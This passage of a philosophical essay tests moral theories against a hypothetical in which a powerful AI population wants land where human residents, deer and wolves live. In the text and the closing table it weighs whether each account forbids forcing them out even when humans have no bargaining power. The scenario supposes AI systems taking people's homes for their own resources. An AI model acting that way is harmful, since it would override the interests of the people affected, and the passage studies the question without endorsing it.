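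Kant's theory requires the AI population to do more than leave the adult residents alone. Korsgaard explains in the paper on animal rights that Kant thought weak people without enforceable rights keep their possessions only "on the sufferance of the strong", even if the strong never take anything. In Kant's view, depending on another's good will already violates a person's freedom. The AI population would therefore have to join a legal order that could enforce the residents' claims against the AIs. But if nobody else is strong enough to enforce those claims, the AI population will have to police itself.

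The AI population might offer to replace the deer and wolves with tamer animals that suffer less. Korsgaard rejects a similar human ambition to remake nature. She calls it gentrification because it removes one community to make room for another that is easier to manage, and does nothing for the original animals. Her view also rules out adding up goods across creatures, so small gains for a billion members of the AI population can't outweigh the loss of the valley. But this makes real conflicts hard to settle, and she concedes that humans can't treat all animals as their own moral standards require.

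Gewirth's theory ranks basic well-being above additive well-being. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* lists life, health, food and shelter under basic well-being, and extra income and wealth under additive well-being, which expands what an agent can do. The AI population wants additional resources and the residents would lose their homes, so under Gewirth's theory the adult residents should win.

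The result for the deer is much less certain. Suppose that a life has an importance of 100 and the AI population's savings have an importance of 8. Under Beyleveld and Pattinson's method, a deer with 0.1 of an agent's status has a claim of 10, which outweighs the savings, so the deer stays. If its status is only 0.05 of an agent's, its claim falls to 5 and it loses. Nobody knows which number is right, or whether such numbers make sense.

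The table adds the other accounts and presents each derivation as its defenders intend it. The last column shows whether the ban would still *apply* if the residents could offer nothing and threaten no one, not whether anyone would obey it.

| Account | What it forbids in the valley | Does the ban depend on the humans' bargaining power? |
|---|---|---|
| Kant | Forcing out the adults, and any cruelty to animals that dulls sympathy | No, but the animals' protection depends on the AI population's psychology |
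| Korsgaard | Forcing out any of the humans, or destroying the community the animals depend on | No |
| Gewirth, with proportionality | Taking the adults' homes, and harming babies or animals for too small a gain | No |
| Beyleveld and Pattinson | Much the same, with babies and animals protected as possible agents | No |
| Discourse ethics | Acting on a norm that the residents couldn't accept; animals rely on advocates | Not in theory, but a population that needs nothing from humans may never argue with them |
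| Smith | Interfering with anyone who can know things and realize desires, including many animals | Partly, since the case for universal goodwill relies on agents being vulnerable to one another |
| Velleman | Nothing directly | Yes, since pressure to behave well comes from needing others' understanding |
| Katsafanas | Nothing directly | There is no ban |
| Street | Whatever the AI population's own values forbid | Only if those values make it relevant |
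| Foot | Nothing, unless good treatment of humans is part of how the AI population lives | Largely, since that would probably reflect a need for human trust |

The deer and wolves have no bargaining power under any of these accounts, and real animals have long had none with humans. Kahn notes how calmly most people accept what happens on factory farms and in research laboratories. Korsgaard observes that people who think such treatment is justified seldom write in its defense, so it can't be continuing because of a lack of published arguments on the animals' side.
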